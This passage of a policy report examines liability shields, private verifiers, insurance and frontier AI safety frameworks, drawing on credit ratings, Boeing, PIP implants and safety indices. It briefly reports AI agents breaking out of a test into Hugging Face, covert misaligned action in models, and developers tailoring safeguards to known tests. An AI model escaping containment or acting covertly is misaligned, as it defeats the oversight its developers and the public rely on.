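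Regulators rewarded facilities that reported their own violations with fewer inspections, especially those with good records. This leniency seems to have been deserved. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves and committed to self-policing improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. These facilities volunteered, so some may have been improving already.

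Companies seem to have disclosed mostly minor violations under the EPA's self-audit policy. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. A company was more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected or prosecuted it. An AI developer with a similar incentive might disclose a late document but not a dangerous capability, unless it expected someone to find the capability anyway.

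State laws varied much more than the federal policy. Some states gave companies a "privilege" that kept their environmental audits out of evidence, while others waived all penalties for self-reported violations. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) used this variation to compare the protections, with data on toxic emissions by industry and state from 1989 to 2003.

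| Protection | Change in toxic emissions | Change in government inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports kept out of evidence | −16% | −5% to −15% |
| Complete immunity for reported violations | +12% | +7% to +17% |

Policies modelled on the EPA's, which only reduced penalties, were also associated with lower emissions, although some of the estimates were not statistically significant. Guerrero and Innes conclude that limited protection encourages companies to look for problems, while complete immunity also removes much of their reason to prevent them. Nearly every state with immunity also had a privilege law. If the estimates are accurate, immunity cancelled about three-quarters of the emissions reduction from privilege.

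States did not adopt these laws at random, and the estimates come from a conference paper, so the exact figures deserve caution. The direction of the effect fits the economic theory of liability shields, in which a generous shield with a low standard does more harm than a limited one. The finding also suggests the option of keeping voluntary test results out of evidence while leaving the developer liable, which the main AI bills have not tried. Developers would then have less to fear from testing, but the freight company might be unable to prove its case. State environmental laws partly avoid this problem because their privilege does not cover information that companies must report under other laws.

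### What immunity does to care

The American military provides an unusually clean test of what happens when patients cannot sue. Active-duty personnel treated at military hospitals cannot sue for malpractice, but family members treated there can. Both groups can sue over care at civilian hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared these groups and also examined military hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients to hospitals they could sue.

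Immunity from malpractice suits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who could not sue also received 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients in deaths, readmissions or other outcomes, but they do not regard this as conclusive. The result supports the argument that fear of lawsuits can lead to precautions that are worth less than they cost.

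This evidence is weaker support for giving AI developers immunity. Most of the doctors were salaried, so they earned nothing extra by testing more or less, and active-duty patients are healthier than average. Doctors also see the patients they might injure, and can lose their licence if they are careless. A later study, *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023), found notably better outcomes for childbirth care outside military bases. That difference may have nothing to do with immunity, but it shows that cheaper care in this system is not always as good.

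### How closely these cases resemble frontier AI

Frontier AI can injure people who never dealt with the developer, might cause rare but enormous losses, and has no settled standard of care. None of the fields with good data on outcomes has all three features.

| Case | Who is harmed | Typical losses | Standard of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital disclosure | Patients | Frequent and limited | Established medical practice |
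| Shareholder suits | Investors | Financial, sometimes large | Detailed securities law |
| SAFETY Act | Often bystanders | Rare and potentially enormous | The department reviews each product |
| Ohio's cybersecurity defence | People whose data the business holds | Frequent, occasionally large | Several published frameworks |
| Device approval | Patients | Frequent injuries, some fatal | Specifications approved for each device |
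| Environmental self-reporting | Often neighbours | EPA relief excludes serious harm | Written regulations |
| Military immunity | Patients | Frequent and limited | Established medical practice |

The hospital results are the most encouraging for disclosure, but they depend on victims knowing whom to blame, and AI victims often don't. A patient knows which hospital was responsible and may be content with an explanation and a fair offer. The freight company might learn which model wrote the worm only from the developer's disclosure, so disclosing could lead to a lawsuit that would not otherwise have been filed. A developer could offer to pay for that kind of damage, but not for a catastrophe that cost more than it owned.

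Medical device approval shows that a certificate can defeat claims when a statute clearly provides for it. But the FDA reviews a fixed design, and the manufacturer needs permission for changes that affect safety. AI developers update their models often, and a model can behave differently when a customer connects it to new tools. A certificate for one version would therefore be much weaker evidence about the system that caused an injury.

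The SAFETY Act is the closest match in the size of the losses and the distance between the company and the victims, but it provides the least evidence. Ohio's law is the closest match for the freight company's case, because a criminal does the damage and the court must decide whether a business took enough care to stop it. Judges applying that law can consult security frameworks that thousands of companies have used for years, while a judge deciding whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable would have much less guidance.

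## Case histories of private verifiers, and insurers as an alternative

A judge with so little guidance would probably give a lot of weight to an outside verifier's opinion of the developer. Private verifiers have a mixed record in other industries. Some approved mortgage securities that collapsed, an airliner with a fatal design flaw, and breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Others helped make boilers, electrical goods and cars safer. The cases differ in who chose the verifier, who paid it, who bore the loss when it made a mistake, who could take away its licence, and how soon mistakes were discovered. Weil thinks who bears the loss matters most, and would therefore have insurers verify AI developers.

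### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before 2008, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on each pool in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, so the highest could be fairly safe even if many of the loans were risky. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) were one kind of security built this way. The bank selling a CDO chose the agencies that rated it, usually Moody's and S&P, and paid their fees.

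Banks wanted the top rating, AAA, because rules prevented many pension funds and other investors from buying anything risky. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech, 2010) reports that more than half of the structured securities Moody's rated were AAA. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded more than 36,000 tranches, nearly a third of which had been AAA.

An issuer can get an inflated rating through ratings shopping or through catering, in which the agencies relax their standards to win the business. Requiring AI developers to disclose every assessment they commission would expose shopping but not catering.

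In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded within a year, which suggests that issuers shopped for ratings. However, they acknowledge that more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Nickerson and Tang studied 2,790 CDOs and found instead that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those rated by only one. They point out that Benmelech and Dlugosz's data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

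Griffin and colleagues also had Moody's and S&P's detailed assumptions for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30% on average, yet they nearly always agreed on which tranches were AAA. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P raised its figure by about 7% above its model's result. In the opposite case, Moody's raised its figure by 3.5%. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, so they were probably not based on better information. This is good evidence that the agencies catered to issuers, although issuers could pressure them only because they could shop for ratings.

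Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that after he rejected one especially doubtful deal, the banker got the AAA ratings from another agency. S&P also gave issuers a version of its rating model, which they could use to see when a CDO had more collateral than its rating required. Every CDO designed around the model therefore repeated any errors in it. An AI developer that knew a verifier's tests in advance could design its safeguards around them in the same way.

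The agencies eventually paid for some of the damage. In 2015, S&P settled with the Justice Department and a group of states for $1.375 billion, more than a year's profit according to Carrier Management (2015). The company acknowledged that in 2005 its executives had delayed new models that would have produced negative ratings (JURIST, *DOJ announces $1.375 billion settlement with S&P*, 2015). Moody's later settled for nearly $864 million. By comparison, financial institutions had written down more than $500 billion by early 2009, according to Benmelech. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never revoked either agency's registration.

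### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of an aircraft maker's own employees do certification work on the agency's behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected these employees under the FAA's supervision. They did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which had software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

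A House committee later published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey, in which 39% of the certifying employees who responded said they felt undue pressure. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and restored part of that power only in 2025.

Boeing bore a large share of the loss from the crashes, roughly $20 billion, which was far more than it could have saved by hurrying the certification. A company can therefore have a lot of money at stake and still judge a risk badly, particularly if the employees making the decision are under deadline pressure.

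### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. European law required a private certifier to approve its quality system. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, which approved the system from 1997. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010 after a high number of implants had ruptured.

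PIP went bankrupt, so women sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to investigate if they had evidence that something was wrong. It left liability to national law. In France, a court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay compensation in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and the highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that patients could, in principle, sue a certifier. In 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

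A certifier can therefore be liable to third parties for careless work, but the threat of such a slow and uncertain judgment gives it little reason to be careful. The FRONTIER Act would weaken this incentive further by letting victims sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct. An IVO deceived by a developer, as TÜV Rheinland was by PIP, would probably owe them nothing.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

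Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

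The think tank interface cites Enron, the German payments company Wirecard and Boeing as reasons not to rely on a company's internal checks. Enron and Wirecard also had outside auditors who approved their accounts for years, so hiring an outsider is not enough either.

Congress responded to Enron in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors re-examine some of each audit firm's work. Some foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in, so researchers could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less.

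Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, but this is encouraging evidence that a public body can make private verifiers more honest. The auditors still had an incentive to cheat on the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine and revised the paperwork for those audits.

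### Boilers, electrical goods and cars

Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. After an explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 local businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as the beginning of the first TÜV. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sold insurance combined with inspection from 1866. An insurer that missed a cracked plate might have to pay for the explosion. Boilers became much safer, though better steel and the engineering codes of the early twentieth century also contributed.

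Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted to know which products could cause fires. Supporters of IVOs often cite UL as a successful private verifier. Weil replies that UL earned its reputation while it answered to insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are also the people it might hurt. Safety rules that require approved equipment probably help too. AI can harm people who bought nothing from its developer, like the freight company whose systems the worm destroyed, so customers would put much less pressure on an AI verifier.

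Cars are a closer comparison because they also injure people who did not buy them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, rates cars on how well they protect their occupants and how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. These insurers pay when a policyholder injures someone, so they want accurate ratings.

The IIHS can also change a test that manufacturers have learned to pass. In 2012 it introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and some manufacturers responded by strengthening only that side. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well. The IIHS soon began rating the passenger side too. A verifier paid by manufacturers would have had less reason to look for this problem.

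| Verifier | Chosen by | Paid by | Who bore the loss | Who could remove it | When errors appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies | Issuer | Issuer | Mostly investors | SEC | After years, many at once |
| Boeing's certifying staff | Boeing | Boeing | Passengers and Boeing | FAA | Within two years of first use |
| TÜV Rheinland | PIP | PIP | Patients, later partly the certifier | German authorities | After about a decade |
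| Arthur Andersen | Enron | Enron | Shareholders and staff | SEC and state boards | After several years |
| Early UL | Fire insurers | Fire insurers | Fire insurers and owners | Its backers | With the next fires |
| Boiler insurers | Boiler owner | Boiler owner | Insurer and owner | State regulators | With the next explosions |
| IIHS | Itself | Car insurers | Car insurers and crash victims | Its funders | Soon, from frequent crashes |

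The boiler owners chose and paid their verifiers, as Enron did. This supports Weil's view that whether the verifier bears the loss matters more than who pays the fee. But verifiers' errors also came to light sooner in the successful cases, because fires, explosions and crashes were common. These cases therefore don't show how well an insurer would judge the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

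### Weil's proposal

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would do the work of an IVO. The insurer could hire the specialists an IVO would hire, or pay an independent firm to test the developer's models. Either way, the insurer would receive the assessment and would lose money if the assessment was wrong. The developer would get no legal immunity.

Suppose an insurer sells $10 billion of cover and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year. Ignoring expenses, a fair premium is $100 million a year. If the insurer carelessly estimates the chance at 0.5%, it charges $50 million and loses an average of $50 million a year. If it estimates too high, the developer could find a cheaper competitor. An IVO that carelessly underestimated the risk would keep its fee, and might win more clients.

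The insurer could also influence how the developer behaves by charging less for good safeguards, or by refusing to renew the policy until the developer fixed a problem. It would charge more when a model's risks were hard to assess, which Weil describes as a tax on opacity. A developer could save money by letting the insurer see its evaluations. This would reward disclosure without producing public reports that plaintiffs' lawyers might use, although a lawyer might still obtain the insurer's file.

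Policies would last a year and cover the whole company instead of one model. The existing policy would cover routine updates, but a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights or an unexpected capability would prompt a fresh assessment. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, in response to the objection that nobody has the data to set a price.

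Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to require developers to carry insurance. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge whether each model was safe. Weil argues that the requirement is necessary because a developer that would go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay.

The plan depends on leaving developers liable. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a comment on the draft of the California report discussed at the start, argues that insurance probably would not work without liability. An insurer has nothing to pay if the law protects its client from being sued. A strong liability shield for certified developers would therefore remove most of the insurer's reason to check them.

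### Disasters too large to insure

No insurer could pay for the worst disasters. Suppose the same 1% risk would cause $200 billion of harm, and the developer has $10 billion of insurance and $5 billion of its own assets. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the risk and prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year. The developer would save only $75 million a year ($50 million in premiums and $25 million in expected losses of its own), so it wouldn't take the precaution.

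Weil accepts this limit. Once losses exceed what it can pay, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Insurers should therefore have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and the government should oversee the risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil gives containment as an example of a precaution that helps with both small and large disasters. Containment failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

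For larger losses, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the damage if one of them causes a catastrophe. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act. Weil's proposal would increase the money available to victims and give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, which few of the other proposals do. But the nuclear scheme spreads a loss over more than 90 reactors, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A careful developer could also go bankrupt because of a careless rival, which would reduce the reward for being careful.

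The government could cover losses above that level, as it does for terrorism under a programme capped at $100 billion a year. This would compensate victims but would not make anyone more careful unless the government charged developers for the risk.

### When insurers misjudge risk

The 2008 crisis is also the most serious counterexample to Weil's argument. The insurance group AIG and specialist bond insurers such as Ambac guaranteed many of the same CDOs that the rating agencies had overrated. They had their own capital at stake and still misjudged the risk. Ambac went bankrupt, and the US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue AIG. The guarantees had brought in steady fees for years before the losses came all at once, much as AI insurance might if catastrophes are rare.

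Weil concedes that good verification requires more than having money at risk. Insurers also need enough capital for the losses they cover, and the insured company has to bear part of each loss. AIG did not have enough capital. A regulator would have to make sure that AI insurers did, which is harder when nobody knows how large the losses could be.

PIP had liability insurance, as French law required of medical device makers. Its insurer did not uncover the fraud, and the policy covered only injuries in France, so many victims abroad got nothing from it. A mandatory insurance law for AI would have to specify which harms and which countries a policy must cover.

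Insurers may also choose to charge for risk without investigating it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' precautions. It adds that insurers cannot tell whether companies have the AI risk controls they claim to have. An insurer would therefore need someone to check, possibly an IVO working for the insurer instead of the developer.

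### How supporters of IVOs respond

Supporters' main answer to the conflict of interest is that the government can revoke an IVO's licence. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says IVOs must deliver rigorous results or lose their licences. Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice.

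The strength of this threat depends on how many clients an IVO has. Suppose its licence is worth $50 million in future profits, of which $10 million comes from a developer that would leave after a harsh report. Leniency is more profitable unless the IVO thinks it has more than a 20% chance of losing the licence as a result. If that developer provides $40 million of the profits, the threshold rises to 80%. Only a few developers are large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, so an IVO could easily depend on one of them.

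Regulators are also reluctant to remove a verifier they can't replace. Andersen's collapse left only four large audit firms, and the rating agencies kept their registrations after 2008. If only two or three IVOs could assess a frontier model, the Under Secretary might hesitate to close one. Temporary bans on taking new clients would be easier to impose, which would make them a more credible threat.

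Conflict-of-interest rules help with the more obvious conflicts. The FRONTIER Act bars a verifier from having a financial interest in the developer, and the Office of Rep. Trahan notes that it would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the AI industry. These rules would have stopped Andersen's consulting work, but they would not have removed a rating agency's incentive to please the clients it wants to be hired by again.

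Voluntary commitments are looser. In a September 2026 accord with the White House, AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could therefore evaluate controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the main risks out of its report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter standards, but the history of rating agencies and auditors supports the complaint. Even an honest audit can fail if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law on auditing hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change employers' behavior.

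Supporters also expect IVOs to compete on quality. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* says that competition between them "drives a race to the top on evaluations". King argues that no developer will want an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but a developer can want a fast, competent and cheap verifier that is also lenient, so King's argument gives a reason to expect efficient IVOs but not strict ones.

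Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the effect of competition depends on who pays the raters. Griffin and colleagues cite research finding that the growth of Fitch, a third agency paid by issuers, made Moody's and S&P's corporate ratings less accurate. They also cite research finding that S&P's ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, which investors paid. Competition between IVOs might therefore work well if insurers or large customers hired them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* itself says that a competitive market suits voluntary checks for everyday harms better than mandatory checks for catastrophic ones.

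### Whether the government can do without expertise

Weil's deepest objection is that a government able to catch a lenient IVO would need the technical expertise that IVOs were supposed to provide. If it had that expertise, it could assess the developers itself.

This is partly right, but checking a sample of work takes fewer people than doing all of it. The accounting inspectors improved audits without auditing every company, and in Gujarat the engineers who rechecked pollution readings repeated only a fifth of them. Both groups had established methods for telling whether the original work was wrong. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports IVOs, says the government shouldn't simply run the tests itself because they don't exist yet. If so, government inspectors would also struggle to tell a bad assessment from a good one.

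King wants Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that already develops AI tests. The first draft of the federal bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year. It could rerun a few of each IVO's tests without power over developers. That seems a sensible compromise, and it amounts to accepting Weil's point that private verification needs a capable public body to support it.

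Weil's plan still requires some public expertise. To decide how much insurance a developer needs, and whether the insurer has enough capital, officials must have some idea of how likely and how costly an AI disaster is. They would need more expertise to oversee risks that exceed the insurer's capital. The plan mainly reduces the need for public expertise on moderate harms, where the insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk.

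### Pooled funds and assigned auditors

Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own verifiers. Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. The largest companies would each contribute about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what big American companies pay for a financial audit. Assessors would have to move on from each developer after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

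Under pooled funding, an assessor does not lose a contract for writing a harsh report, but the money still comes from the industry. Companies could leave a voluntary fund or press it to hire more lenient assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, start the fund, which makes the nonprofit's independence especially important. According to Fathom, Anthropic has also called for pooled funding and for safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

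The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees and assign each audit. Developers would join the fee scheme voluntarily, so the least careful could stay out unless another law required an audit.

Congress has considered assigned verifiers before. After the financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed a government body that would choose which agency rated each new structured security. The resulting law told the SEC to study the idea and adopt it unless another system would work better. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reports that SEC staff asked for more research. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff recommended a public discussion of this proposal and two other options. The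 SEC never began assigning rating agencies.

For frontier AI, a fund or clearinghouse would also have few assessors to assign. The developer would still control access to its models and records, so even a well-chosen assessor could miss what the developer withheld.

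## What frontier AI companies have disclosed, and whether rivals followed

AI developers have published safety frameworks and test results since 2023, at first voluntarily and now partly because the law requires it. If disclosure starts a race to the top, developers should have published more over time and matched one another's improvements in safeguards. This has sometimes happened, but companies have also followed one another in weakening their promises.

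### Two indices of disclosure and safety

Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's main model, such as whether the company has disclosed how much computing power it used for training, and award a point for each yes. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

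Some of the early rise came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies released information they had not published before. This suggests that companies can become more open when asked by someone who will publish their answers.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies that scored badly, such as xAI. So they also compared what individual companies disclosed in each year. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. All nine companies that appeared in both editions wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to write the reports for Anthropic and Mistral.

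IBM scored 95 in 2025, while the large frontier developers ranked in the middle. The researchers suggested that these developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, publicity affects them much as it affected the water utilities and workplaces discussed earlier, discouraging very bad results more than it encourages very good ones.

The transparency index doesn't measure safety, since a company can earn a point by disclosing a bad practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, tries to grade safety directly. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies on the American school scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and a C+ 2.3.

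| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 | Full safety framework published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

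The leading companies have improved since the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index in 2024. In that edition, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies a D+ or lower, according to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. There is also some sign of rivalry among the leaders. Anthropic had the best score in every area in the December edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but by the following summer OpenAI had overtaken it in risk assessment by running a broader set of tests and using more outside testers.

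Most of the lower-ranked companies did not catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) had already warned that the gap between companies was widening. A year later, Meta had improved, but xAI and DeepSeek had each fallen from a D to an F. OpenAI's lower grade matters much less, because its score was only 0.02 short of a C+.

Small changes in these grades may not reflect changes at the companies. In 2026 the institute added a panel member and two indicators, on military use and on major safety incidents. Its reviewers cannot verify what companies tell them, and they often cannot distinguish a company with weak safeguards from one that publishes little. Some indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, such as by answering its survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely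 a model performs in use.

The survey itself has prompted some disclosure. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies took part for the first time in December 2025. Five of the nine answered again in 2026, although xAI stopped. Scandal can also prompt disclosure. By July 2025, OpenAI was the only company the institute assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it had done so only after journalists revealed that the policy restricted criticism of the company.

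### How safety frameworks spread

The spread of safety frameworks is the most cited example of a race to the top in AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first framework that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frameworks by early 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

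Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. At least six of the twelve frameworks on METR's list came out that month. The deadline probably explains most of these, because competition for customers or staff would have given companies no reason to publish within days of one another.

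OpenAI's framework is the most likely case of a company imitating a rival, because OpenAI published it before any deadline. But OpenAI may have been responding to the British request, which had come only weeks earlier, or to METR, which was promoting the idea throughout the industry. Not every company kept its promise. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments, but two years later the Future of Life Institute was still urging them to publish a full framework.

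A framework could also be what economists call cheap talk, a statement that a company can make or break without consequence. The institute's reviewers suspect some cheap talk. They found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

However, at least one framework has led to costly action. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the misuse of its models for biological weapons because it could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold in the company's framework. OpenAI took similar precautions with a new product two months later. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, or the two companies' models may have reached the same level of capability at about the same time.

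### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version set out the safeguards each level of capability would require and committed the company to pause if it did not have them. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

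Anthropic says it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe, since "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

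An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. A "highly capable" model means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
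| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but not necessarily delay |

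Anthropic's commitment to match a rival's better safeguard makes the race to the top a written policy. The commitment depends on Anthropic knowing what the rival has done, and the company acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. This is a good argument for verified disclosure, because credible evidence about rivals would strengthen these promises.

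Verification would help less if one competitor remained careless, because the commitment to match strong safeguards applies only if every relevant competitor has them. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only about a third. The commitment to delay while in the lead resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it takes precautions only as far as its lead allows.

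The policy does not let Anthropic drop its existing safeguards whenever a rival releases a model without them. The company still promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, and it has kept the option of pausing in other circumstances. However, it no longer promises unconditionally to stop if stronger safeguards are not ready for a more dangerous model.

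In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to reserve the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind, in its February 2025 revision, presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said their benefit to society depended on others adopting them too. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had built a durable replacement.

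People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, argues that the policy had always included a warning that key commitments might change if other developers did not make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firm commitment. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replies that Anthropic could have made the policy explicitly conditional from the start, and that the change is therefore "massive". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider all such commitments worthless.

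The critics have the stronger argument about how the revision affects other companies. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know what Anthropic will do, and a promise that Anthropic can revise when competition intensifies gives that rival little assurance. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the revision makes it harder for developers to trust one another to be careful.

Anthropic began to disclose more during the same period in which it reduced its commitments. Its new policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, but lists ways the company could be wrong, including that its models might be better at covert action than it believes. Supporters of disclosure want this kind of candour, but a plaintiff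 could quote it in court.

### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 made frameworks compulsory for large developers on 1 January 2026. The five American companies in the institute's index had all published frameworks or drafts by February 2025, so the law could do little to increase the number of companies that had one. Any effect should therefore appear in the contents of the frameworks.

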